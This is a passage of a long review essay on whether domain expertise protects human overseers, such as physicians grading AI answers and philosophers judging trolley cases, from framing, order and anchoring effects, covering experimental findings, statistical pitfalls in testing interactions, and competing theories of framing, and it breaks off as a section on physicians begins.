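# Does Domain Expertise Make Human Overseers Less Susceptible to Framing, Order and Anchoring Effects?

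## Framing, order and anchoring effects, and how to test whether expertise reduces them

Framing, order and anchoring effects are changes in a person's judgment caused by how a case is presented when its facts stay the same. Psychologists described them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly from experiments with students, and researchers have since looked for them in physicians, judges, accountants and philosophers. The effects matter for overseeing AI because people grade, compare and correct much of what AI systems produce, and developers pay specialists to do part of that work. Experiments can test whether specialist knowledge makes these judgments steadier, but it is easy to design such experiments badly.

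Radiation oncologists already grade AI answers, so they make a convenient example. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (2025), physicians submitted questions about radiotherapy and then rated four answers to each, some from clinical experts and some from a language model, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). They also marked any answer that could harm a patient. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid who had written them.

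Framing, order and anchoring effects can each change the score one of these physicians gives an answer, even when its medical content stays the same. Suppose she gives a 4 to an answer that says a treatment controls the tumour in 90 of 100 patients. If the answer said instead that the tumour returns in 10 of 100, she might give it a 3, which is a framing effect. She might also give it a 3 if she had just read a superb answer and a 5 if she had just read a sloppy one, which is an order effect. If the grading form showed a provisional score of 2 from an automated grader, her own score might move down toward it, which is an anchoring effect.

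Shuffling the order of the answers spreads the advantage of a good position across all of them, so no source gains on average. Counterbalancing, where every order appears equally often, does this more exactly. But each grade still includes any bias from the answer's position, and shuffling does not reduce the effects of wording.

### The three effects

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. The standard demonstration comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), in which students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first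 programme. Another group of 155 read the same options described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first programme.

Framing also affects evaluations that involve no gamble. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framing Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) cites an experiment in which people rated ground beef as tastier when it was labeled "75% lean" than when it was labeled "25% fat".

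An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the sequence in which the same cases, options or pieces of evidence appear. Survey researchers distinguish primacy, where people favour what came first, from recency, where they favour what came last. Which one occurs depends partly on the task. Researchers usually test for order effects by showing A before B to some people and B before A to others, then checking whether judgments differ with the order. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test of this kind on three language models used as annotators. All three showed some order dependence, so using a language model as the grader does not by itself remove order effects.

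An anchoring effect is the influence of a previously seen value, the anchor, on a later estimate. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

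The effects can overlap. In another experiment from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. With the numbers in ascending order the median guess was 512, and in descending order it was 2,250. Only the order differed, but the proposed mechanism is anchoring: people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little from there. (The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups missed by a mile.)

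Anchors in AI-assisted work are usually less arbitrary than a number from a wheel of fortune. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI had already filled in. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology estimates moved toward the AI's number, a shift that researchers measure as weight of advice. Moving toward a competent adviser's number can be sensible, but it becomes automation bias when the reviewer accepts the output without adequate checking.

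### Accuracy and susceptibility

Developers want specialists because non-experts have trouble telling whether a specialist answer is right, and generic help does not obviously fix that. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), non-experts judged a language model's answers to complex questions from specialist domains, some with AI-written research guidelines. The guidelines did not improve their performance overall, and in the first wave of the study, people who had them did worse than those who did not.

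The alternative is to pay for the knowledge, which has become a large business. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the training-data start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. In medicine, the evaluation dataset HealthBench includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI response met a criterion. Its use of GPT-4.1 as an automated grader is also justified by comparison with physicians, since the model agrees with them roughly as well as they agree with each other.

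*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Only 2.4% of the variation comes from some physicians being stricter than others, while 81.8% is residual variation that combines physicians' different reactions to particular cases with their inconsistency from one occasion to the next. Wording and order could account for some of that residual, or for almost none of it. These figures cannot show which, because nobody deliberately varied the presentation.

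Developers hire specialists in the hope of getting accurate judgments, meaning ones that match the truth often or closely. Susceptibility is a separate quantity that measures how far judgments move when only the frame, order or anchor changes. Suppose 20 of 100 AI answers contain an error, and reviewers estimate the number after seeing either a low or a high anchor. Specialists guess 17 after the low anchor and 23 after the high one, while laypeople guess 32 and 38. The specialists are much closer to the truth, but both groups' estimates differ by 6 between the two anchors. Low susceptibility doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a reviewer who gives every answer a 3 is immune to framing but provides useless ratings.

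Something like the first pattern appears in data on overconfidence, a related bias. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes a comparison of information technology experts with undergraduates on questions such as what share of Americans used online banking in January 2001. The experts' estimates were more accurate. But when both groups gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value, the experts' ranges were narrower, and both groups' ranges contained it less than half the time. The experts were about as overconfident as the undergraduates, despite knowing more. This result doesn't show how experts respond to anchors, but it does make it unsafe to assume that people who know more are harder to sway.

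### Testing the interaction

To test whether expertise reduces an effect, a researcher randomly assigns the frame, order or anchor within a group of experts and within a comparison group, then checks whether it changed the experts' responses less. This tests for an interaction between presentation and group, meaning that the impact of one factor changes with the level of the other (Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues, 2022, *Interaction effect*).

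The test cases must come from the experts' own field, because expertise transfers poorly to other fields. Chess masters recall positions from real games far better than novices do, but they lose that advantage when the pieces are arranged at random.

Suppose 200 specialists and 200 laypeople are deciding whether to approve an AI diagnostic tool. Half of each group reads that the tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the other half reads that it is wrong in 10 of 100. The invented results are as follows.

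| Group | Approve, "right in 90" | Approve, "wrong in 10" | Shift | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Laypeople | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 2.3 |

The interaction is 20 minus 10, or 10 percentage points. The odds ratio expresses the same shifts on another scale. The odds of a response are the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it. The odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. For laypeople, the ratio is 70/30 divided by 50/50, or 2.3. For specialists, it is 60/40 divided by 50/50, or 1.5. For the disease problem, with 72% in one condition and 22% in the other, it is about 9.

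The choice of scale can change how experts compare with novices. A move from 50% to 60% and a move from 80% to 90% are both ten percentage points, but their odds ratios are 1.5 and 2.25. If experts start from a higher baseline, as they often will on cases they know well, they can look no more susceptible than novices in percentage points but clearly more susceptible in odds ratios.

The usual measure for ratings is Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation. If an answer averages 3.8 under one wording and 3.5 under another, and grades have a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.3. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated medical advice as more reliable under a "human" label than under an "AI" label, with d = 0.28. This effect is closely related to framing but not strictly the same, because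 a label adds a claim about the source. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader from the "human" group gives a higher rating than a random reader from the "AI" group about 58% of the time. A gap that small can't be seen in a single grade, but it could change the ranking of similar models.

Framing effects are often of this order or somewhat larger. Piñon and Gambara pooled 51 papers from 1997 to 2003 and found an average d of 0.44 for risky choices like the disease problem and 0.26 for attributes like the fat in beef, with a lot of variation between studies. Students supplied 83% of the effect sizes, so these averages are a fair guide to the comparison group but a poor one to experts. Because d is measured relative to the spread of responses, the same shift in raw points produces a larger d for experts if their grades cluster more tightly than laypeople's.

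### Common errors of inference

An effect found in experts may still be smaller than the same effect in novices. Tversky and Kahneman mention that they saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, but they give no figures for either group. This is good evidence that medical training does not eliminate framing effects, but physicians' choices could still have shifted half as much as students' did. Similar caution applies to *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which found that the author label on an argument changed people's ratings of it and suggests that familiarity with AI alone may not protect against this. A shift among people who know AI well rules out complete protection, but testing for partial protection requires comparing them with people who know little about AI.

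The opposite error is to conclude that expertise protects against an effect because the effect is statistically significant in laypeople but not in experts. In the invented table, with 100 people in each cell, the laypeople's shift of 20 points is significant (p is about 0.003) and the specialists' shift of 10 points is not (p is about 0.15). However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two shifts runs from about −9 to 29 points, which includes zero, so these data don't establish that expertise reduces the effect.

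Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, complained of encountering this mistake twice within a couple of weeks, in a leading political scientist's talk and in a psychologist's paper. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, explain that the remedy is a single test that compares the two effects directly. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (2021) examined experiments that needed this test to show whether a treatment affected males and females differently, and found it in only 29% of them.

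A non-significant interaction also doesn't show that experts and novices are equally susceptible. The same interval is consistent with specialists shifting anywhere from 9 points more than laypeople to 29 points less, so the experiment was too small to settle the question. Detecting a true difference of 10 points four times out of five would take roughly 750 people per cell, and it would be hard to recruit that many radiation oncologists. To claim equality, a researcher can use an equivalence test, which means naming in advance the smallest difference that would matter and then showing that the data exclude anything larger. Effects that do reach significance in small samples tend to be overestimates.

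Even a solid interaction doesn't show that expertise caused the difference, because researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of medical practice. Experts also differ from students in age, and often in test scores. Larrick and Feiler review one study that found people with higher intelligence-test scores less prone to some judgment biases, though the biases named are overconfidence and hindsight bias, not framing, order or anchoring effects. Another study they review linked ageing to greater susceptibility to framing. Comparing senior physicians with undergraduates could therefore overstate or understate the effect of medical knowledge.

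### Who counts as an expert

Larrick and Feiler define expertise as domain-specific knowledge, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. That performance standard is demanding, and some researchers instead identify experts by credentials, reputation or peer nomination. These don't guarantee superior performance, since even an astrologer can have all three. Clinical psychologists can have them too, yet early studies found practising clinicians no better than psychology students at psychological diagnosis.

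Years in the job are also a weak substitute, because people stop improving when their cases stop challenging them. Stated confidence is only loosely related to performance. A track record is better, provided it is long. Economists whose extreme forecasts came true did much worse in their later forecasts, presumably because luck played a large part in their early success.

Job rank is also an imperfect measure of expertise, because one title can cover both novices and experts. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, drew its expert responses and scores from 135 physicians, of whom 80 were residents, doctors still in specialist training. Residents were the novices in a skin-disease experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, which Larrick and Feiler recount. The experiment gave physicians a photograph of a skin condition, a written list of the signs visible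 in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Residents diagnosed more accurately when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because it disrupted their practised way of looking. A researcher who had pooled residents and dermatologists as "physicians" might well have found no effect, because the gain in one group would have offset the loss in the other.

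## Philosophers judging moral cases

Moral philosophers are a natural group for testing whether expertise reduces framing and order effects, because their job includes judging short written cases. When a philosopher proposes a rule about, say, when killing is permissible, colleagues apply it to invented cases, and if it implies an intolerable verdict in one of them, that counts against the rule. They judge these cases by intuition, meaning that they don't consciously infer their judgments from anything else.

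From the early 2000s, experimenters showed that intuitions about philosophical cases shift with details that seem irrelevant to their truth, such as which case a person read first. But nearly all the participants were laypeople, mostly American undergraduates, as Horvath (2022) recounts in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*. Many philosophers replied that trained philosophers' intuitions escape these influences, a claim that became known as the expertise defense.

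### Why training might help

Kirk Ludwig defended this claim by analogy with mathematics, as Rini (2015) summarises in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. Ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about the sizes of infinite collections, but nobody distrusts mathematicians for that reason. Timothy Williamson argued that we should presume professional philosophers to be considerably better at thought experiments than laypeople, and that anyone who doubts this must provide evidence. Both also suggested that training might help people notice ambiguity and recognise which details of a case matter. Those skills are at least relevant, since someone who falls for a framing effect has missed that two descriptions are equivalent.

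Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues objected to the analogy between philosophy and mathematics. They argued that experts in other fields learn from prompt correction, which philosophers rarely get for their verdicts on cases.

Horvath distinguishes two kinds of expertise, mastery and immunity. Masters judge far better than laypeople across the board, as in chess, where a typical international master loses to a typical club player in about 0.6% of games. Immunity is the narrower ability to resist distorting influences. Philosophers don't seem to be masters, because their verdicts on cases are too close to everyone else's. For example, 84% of philosophers of language and 77% of laypeople gave the same answer to a famous puzzle about what proper names refer to. Philosophers might still be immune, though, and experimenters can test that directly.

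### Trolley cases and the order of presentation

Most of the tests use versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley but not to push the man. A well-known explanation is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which here amounts to the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

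Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed pairs of cases like these in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people without an advanced degree. They also used pairs about moral luck (a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely) and about acts and omissions (snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer your own). All three groups showed order effects of similar size. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, reports that 54% of the philosophers rated the two actions in the trolley pair as equally bad when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first.

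Schwitzgebel and Cushman explain the pattern by people's wish to be consistent and a difference in how firmly they hold the two verdicts. Someone who reads Push first condemns it, then reads Switch, which looks similar. Their intuition that diverting the trolley is all right is fairly weak, so they rate Switch as bad too. Someone who reads Switch first tends to accept it, but their intuition against pushing a man to his death is too strong to change for the sake of consistency, so they rate the two cases differently.

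Kauppinen prefers a more charitable explanation, in which the first case draws attention to a genuine moral consideration, such as the wrongness of using people as means, and that consideration then weighs more heavily in the second. On both accounts, order mainly affects weak intuitions. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) makes the stronger claim that order changes only verdicts on actions that people normally accept, and only when the case immediately before is one they condemn.

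Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their follow-up study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), to give philosophers every chance to do better. They recruited online through philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States, excluding anyone they had contacted for the earlier study. They analysed answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had a PhD, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects, 87% of whom had a PhD. The median age band was 45 to 54 in both groups. Because the groups were similar in education and age, this is a much better comparison than one between professors and undergraduates.

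Each participant rated two runaway-boxcar cases, Switch and either Push or a variant called Drop, where a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across both groups, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a change from mildly good to mildly bad (d = 0.62). Order had smaller effects on Push, which averaged 5.5 in first position and 5.2 in second (d = 0.18), and on Drop, which averaged 4.8 and 4.3 (d = 0.31). So order mostly, but not only, affected ratings of the action that people normally accept.

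Because ratings of Switch changed with the order of the cases, so did the share of people who rated both cases in a pair the same. Of those who saw Switch first, 24% gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% with Switch first and 70% with Drop first.

Philosophers did not shift significantly less than the other academics on any of these measures. The ratings analysis had at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small interaction. In the analysis of equal ratings, the order effect was smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This is the study's most favourable result for the expertise defense, and a modest benefit remains possible.

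### The disease problem

The same participants then answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In one, a disease threatened 800 people, and in the other, a nuclear meltdown threatened 600. Each person saw one problem's outcomes described as people saved and the other's as deaths, in random order. The two problems produced framing effects of about the same size, so the researchers combined their results. The table shows how many people chose the gamble in the first problem they saw.

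| Group | Gamble, "die" wording | Gamble, "saved" wording | Shift | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points | 7.9 |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points | 6.4 |

These effects are very large, close to the one Tversky and Kahneman found in students in 1981. The effect was slightly larger among philosophers than among other academics, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

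How much this shows depends on how large a difference the study could have missed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that their test had a 95% chance of detecting an interaction odds ratio of 1.23, or its reciprocal, 0.81. The test is less sensitive than this sounds, because the way they coded the variables makes the interaction odds ratio the fourth root of the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios. A value of 1.23 therefore means that one group's odds ratio is about 2.3 times the other's.

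The confidence interval is more useful. Converted in the same way, it runs from an odds ratio for philosophers about a quarter smaller than the other academics' to one about twice as large. In percentage points, philosophers could plausibly have shifted anywhere from about 3 points less than the others to 17 points more. This nearly rules out any worthwhile protection from expertise, at least for this problem.

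The psychologist David Mandel doubts that the two wordings describe the same facts. He argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and a stated number of deaths as a minimum too. On that reading, the safe programme is better than the gamble when the outcomes are described as lives saved and worse when they are described as deaths. People whose choice changes with the wording would then be responding sensibly to two different problems.

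Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, on Mandel's account, the pattern should have been the same whether a problem came first or second, because the wording was the same. Choices in the second problem instead moved strongly toward those people made when the opposite wording came first. The odds ratios in the paper imply that roughly 60% of people chose the gamble in the second problem under either wording, so the framing effect had almost disappeared. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that philosophers who know this literature presumably realise that the numbers are meant to be exact, and should have shown a smaller effect if Mandel were right.

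The reply doesn't completely rule out the "at least" reading. A person could take "200 will be saved" as a minimum, choose the safe programme, and then choose it again in the second problem to be consistent. But then the second choice would depend on which problem came first, which is an order effect. Mandel's reading could explain away some of the framing effect in philosophers, but it wouldn't show that their choices didn't depend on how the problems were presented.

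### Reflection and familiarity as remedies

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told a random half of their participants to slow down, because philosophers might object that answering a survey is not how they do philosophy. They asked this group to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it. This advice is directly relevant to someone facing a framing effect. They also added a 15-second delay between each case and its question.

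Participants told to reflect took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the rest. They were also less likely to rate the two trolley cases as equally bad (39% against 54%). But the instructions did not detectably reduce the order and framing effects, in philosophers or in anyone else. A minute and a half is short for philosophical reflection, though it is probably more time than many people who rate AI answers for a living can spend on each one.

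Philosophers who said they were familiar with the problems were not measurably less susceptible than the other philosophers. Neither were those who claimed expertise on them or said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment. For trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 77% of the philosophers reported familiarity, 20% expertise and 40% a stable opinion. For framing effects and loss aversion, the figures were 62%, 13% and 26%.

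The 104 professors who specialised in ethics showed a larger order effect than the other philosophers. When Switch came first, 26% of them rated the two cases as equally bad, and when it came second, 56% did. Among the other philosophers, the figure rose from 42% to 52%. This is weak evidence that specialising in ethics makes people more susceptible to order, because the interaction was not significant (p = 0.06) and was one of eleven comparisons between subgroups. Schwitzgebel and Cushman urge caution about it. The subgroups were also small, so the study could reliably detect a difference between them only if one subgroup's odds ratio was roughly three to five times another's. It could have missed a moderate benefit from familiarity, although the trends in the trolley data pointed the other way.

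The result surprised the researchers. They wrote that they were still inclined to think people with enough expertise won't be much swayed. They doubted, for example, that Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work helped make the trolley problem famous, would change her verdict with the order of the cases. But they had not found any level of expertise that was high enough.

### Mixed results on other effects

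*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2022) tested whether five effects sway the moral judgments of laypeople and of philosophers who specialised or were competent in ethics. The study used a version of the disease problem for one effect and a shark case for another. In the shark case, a man can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the wording. The other three effects were mental accounting (treating equal costs differently because of how they are grouped), the decoy effect (a shift in preference caused by adding an unattractive option), and a change between first-person and third-person description.

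Moral philosophers were less susceptible than laypeople to two of the five effects, those in the disease problem and the shark case. The wording clearly affected both groups in the disease problem, but had a significant effect only on laypeople in the shark case. Wiegmann told Schwitzgebel that the philosophers' advantage on the disease problem remains significant after a correction for testing several effects (p = 0.006), but their advantage on the shark case does not. Across all five effects, philosophers were somewhat less susceptible than laypeople, but the difference was not significant.

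The advantage on the disease problem conflicts with the 2015 study, where philosophers showed, if anything, the larger effect. The conflict might be due to chance or to differences in the materials, since Horvath and Wiegmann asked people how far they agreed with a claim, while participants in the earlier study chose a programme. The comparison groups also differed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no benefit when they compared philosophers with other academics, most of whom had PhDs, whereas Horvath and Wiegmann found some benefit when they compared them with laypeople. These results would fit if the protection comes from long education, or from the abilities that get people through it, and philosophy itself adds little. No published experiment has separated these explanations by giving all three groups the same materials, so this remains a guess.

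Horvath and Wiegmann think even a real advantage is "cold comfort" for the expertise defense, because nobody could have predicted without running experiments which effects philosophers would resist. Wiegmann admits having expected, before hearing of the 2015 results, that the framing of the disease problem would not affect philosophers at all.

An earlier experiment seemed to show that framing affected philosophers too, but differently from undergraduates. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, varied whether the person facing a dilemma was "you" or a stranger. In one dilemma, an army captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners, but tells a visitor that if the visitor kills one, he will free the rest. Among undergraduates, 19% said that they themselves would be morally obliged to accept, and 53% said that a stranger called Jim would be. Philosophers showed the reverse pattern,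 with 36% for themselves and 9% for Jim. The pattern also reversed in a version of Switch, where 89% of philosophers thought it permissible for "you" to divert the trolley and 64% thought it permissible for a bystander called John. In an earlier study of undergraduates, the figures were 65% and 90%.

This result is probably a false positive. The two experiments included only 62 and 49 philosophers, split between two conditions. Horvath and Wiegmann used the same manipulation in a much more powerful study and found no significant effect in either group. Even if the effect is real, it may not be a bias. Joanna Demaree-Cotton has pointed out that philosophers know morally relevant facts about themselves that they don't know about a barely described stranger.

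Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) found a less excusable effect. They gave expert ethicists two versions of Push with nine people on the track. One offered only pushing and doing nothing, and the other added four options, such as dropping two people through a trapdoor. Pushing and doing nothing had the same consequences in both. Kauppinen reports that 32% of ethicists found pushing acceptable in the two-option case when they saw it first, compared with 55% of those who had already seen the six-option case. Horvath reports that the corresponding effect was highly significant in ethicists and not significant in laypeople. That contrast doesn't establish that ethicists are more susceptible than laypeople, but the 23-point shift indicates that they are far from immune.

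Results were slightly more favorable to philosophers in Guido Löhr's study of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people a perfectly happy but artificial stream of experience for the rest of their lives. Löhr asked the same people about different versions of the choice whether to use the machine. Philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople, though 29% of the philosophers still contradicted themselves.

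In his survey of this work, written for a volume due out in 2023, Horvath concludes that the intuitive expertise philosophers hope for is "largely a myth". He applies a strict standard, requiring substantially greater resistance across a wide range of cases, because philosophers would need that to ignore the experiments. The evidence is more mixed on whether expertise reduces susceptibility at all. Trained philosophers show the same effects as other people, usually at about the same size, though a few results suggest a modest advantage, depending on the effect and the comparison group.

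### Do surveys test the relevant skill?

Rini thinks experiments like the 2012 one do not test expertise, because the cases are too familiar. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years already has an answer to it. She should repeat that answer when asked again, whatever order the cases come in and whether or not philosophers have better intuitions than other people. Since order did change some philosophers' answers, those philosophers must have been doing something other than repeating an answer they already had.

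Rini considers four possibilities. Some participants may not have been experts, some may not have paid enough attention to recognise the cases, and some may never have settled on an answer and gave one only because the survey required it. In these three situations, the result would be weak evidence of how philosophers judge when they work carefully. The fourth possibility is that participants' answers are unstable over time, which threatens the expertise defense only if they fail to notice. An experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright provides some evidence that people do notice, since laypeople were less confident in the verdicts that order could change.

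The 2015 study answers part of this. The enforced delay makes inattention a less likely explanation, and the philosophers who claimed expertise or a stable prior opinion were no less susceptible than the rest. But there were not many of them, and they described their opinions as stable only after answering, in a survey with no "no settled view" option. Rini would prefer a test in which the same philosophers answer at two different times and report their confidence, so that researchers can check whether the confident ones changed their minds.

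She also points out that philosophers' intuitions might be as changeable as anyone's, but that philosophers might be experts at using them, by discarding the shaky ones before building a theory. The 2012 study is relevant here too, because it asked participants, after they had judged the cases, whether they accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Among philosophers, 62% accepted it if they had seen Switch first and 46% if they had seen it second. Everybody had judged both cases by then, so the order was affecting which general principle they endorsed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that philosophical skill was helping people to rationalise whatever verdicts they had reached.

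This was the most damaging finding for philosophers, and it did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. But the second study differed from the first in several ways, and only 66 philosophers both followed a procedure close to the original and had no prior knowledge of this research, which is too few to rule out an effect of the original size. However, philosophers who had judged Drop were more likely than those who had judged Push to say that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming them impersonally (32% against 22%). So the cases people have just seen may influence their principles, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that order influences their verdicts on cases.

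Kauppinen objects that surveys remove the context in which philosophers use their skill. Thomson introduced her cases in an argument about whether doing harm is always worse than allowing it. Her readers knew what depended on the answer and which other cases to compare, but survey participants do not. Kauppinen also notes that the trolley studies asked how bad each action was, whereas the philosophical dispute is about whether it is permissible. Philosophers also revise their first verdicts in response to criticism, which a one-off survey cannot capture. In *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, Egler and Ross (2018) defend philosophers on similar lines. They argue that philosophical inquiry involves several different practices and that a partial version of the expertise defense holds once these are distinguished.

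Some of this defense is persuasive, but if expertise works only when the expert knows which theory is at stake, it works exactly where she is most likely to favour her own side, as Rini pointed out to Kauppinen. This condition also makes the defense hard to test. Kauppinen concedes that he isn't convinced there is any way to test for expertise with cases other than using one's own judgment to assess other people's.

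### Judgments without a known right answer

Tobia and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted way to check whether a moral claim is true, and that most of the methods philosophers like rely on moral intuitions themselves. Experiments on cases such as the trolley problem can therefore measure susceptibility but not accuracy. Daniel Kahneman, quoted in the lecture slides *Framing Effects*, went further. He thought that in some cases there is no underlying preference for the frame to distort. If that is right about the disease problem, training in ethics could not help a person see past the wording to what she really thinks.

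Experts in many other fields can find out whether they were right. Physicians can see whether a tumour returns, and a physician who knows the recurrence rate for a treatment can ignore a report's wording. Chess is a clearer example because computers can check the moves. In a study that Horvath describes, order effects influenced chess masters solving problems but not grandmasters, who are stronger players. Horvath suggests that immunity may be a by-product of very great mastery. Philosophers have little opportunity to reach that level because they seldom find out whether a verdict was right.

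The trolley results suggest a reason expertise would help. Order shifted ratings of Switch by a full point, but ratings of Push by less than a third of a point. Presentation had the most influence where people had no firm view. In a field with settled facts, expertise can make a doubtful case clear, so that wording or order matters less. Philosophical training doesn't make Switch clear, since someone who knows all the arguments on both sides may be as torn as before.

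The experiments with philosophers are therefore a poor guide to how a radiation oncologist will check the dose in an AI answer, but a better guide to how the oncologist will judge whether the answer was too blunt for a frightened patient or whether the system should have declined to reply. A doctorate, a warning about framing effects and an instruction to think carefully may make very little difference to those judgments.

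## Gain and loss wording: physicians, judges, intelligence agents and accountants

Physicians, judges and accountants work with settled facts more often than moral philosophers do, so if expertise reduces the effect of wording in any field, it should do so in theirs.

### Two kinds of framing

Most experiments on these groups compare gain wording with loss wording. In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure option and a gamble, as in the disease problem that philosophers answered. In attribute framing, they judge one thing from a description of one of its properties, such as an operation's 90% survival rate or 10% mortality rate, and usually rate it more highly when the wording is positive.

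Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, estimates the effect in the disease problem at about d = 0.6, which is larger than the average of 0.44 that Piñon and Gambara found for risky choices in general. The estimate is fairly safe because it draws on a replication project that counted every result, significant or not, and on a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

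There are fewer pooled estimates for attribute framing. One, on food, found an overall effect of d = 0.47, but the effect was 0.82 on people's attitudes and only 0.05 on their intentions. Grades are closer to attitudes than to intentions, so this result is a concern for anyone who relies on grades.

### Why wording changes choices

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory is the leading explanation of risky-choice framing. It holds that people evaluate gains and losses from a reference point rather than final outcomes. It also holds that each further unit matters less the further it is from that point, so the first life saved feels like more than the six-hundredth.

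A gamble that yields x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth π(p)v(x), where v is the value of the outcome and π is the weight people give to its probability. The theory produces the effect if, for example, π(p) is p itself and v is the square root, taken as negative for losses, which has roughly the right shape. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so the sure option has the higher value. In terms of deaths, losing 400 people for certain is worth −√400, or −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value.

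This curve does not depend on how much a person knows, but Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, identify two habits that would protect someone from framing effects. One is to translate every description into a standard form, such as survival rates, before choosing. The other is to compare options by expected value, which is 200 survivors for both disease programmes under either wording. People rarely do either spontaneously. Professional training might instil both, so prospect theory is compatible with experts doing better.

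Fuzzy-trace theory is less encouraging. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) explain in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* that, according to the theory, people register the exact numbers in a problem and, in parallel, its gist, meaning the simple distinctions that seem to matter. The simplest is between some and none. In the "saved" wording, people see a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving nobody, which favours the sure option. In the "die" wording, they see a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble. Comparing the exact numbers can't reverse these preferences, because the options have equal expected values.

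According to this theory, experts rely on gist more than novices do because they have learned from experience to ignore detail and look for what a situation means. They may therefore show framing effects as large as those of novices, or larger, even if they are excellent at arithmetic.

The two theories make different predictions when the experimenter deletes the words "a two-thirds probability that nobody will be saved" and leaves only the one-third chance of saving 600. In prospect theory, saving nobody has a value of zero, so the deletion should change nothing. In fuzzy-trace theory, the deletion removes the contrast between saving some people and saving none, so the framing effect should shrink. Reyna and colleagues report that people often become indifferent between the options when these words are missing. That favours fuzzy-trace theory, though it may not be a complete explanation.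 Kühberger describes a comparison of four models in which a mixture of them fitted most people best.

### Physicians choosing treatments and rating drugs

In the best-known experiment on physicians, McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation (*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, 1982).

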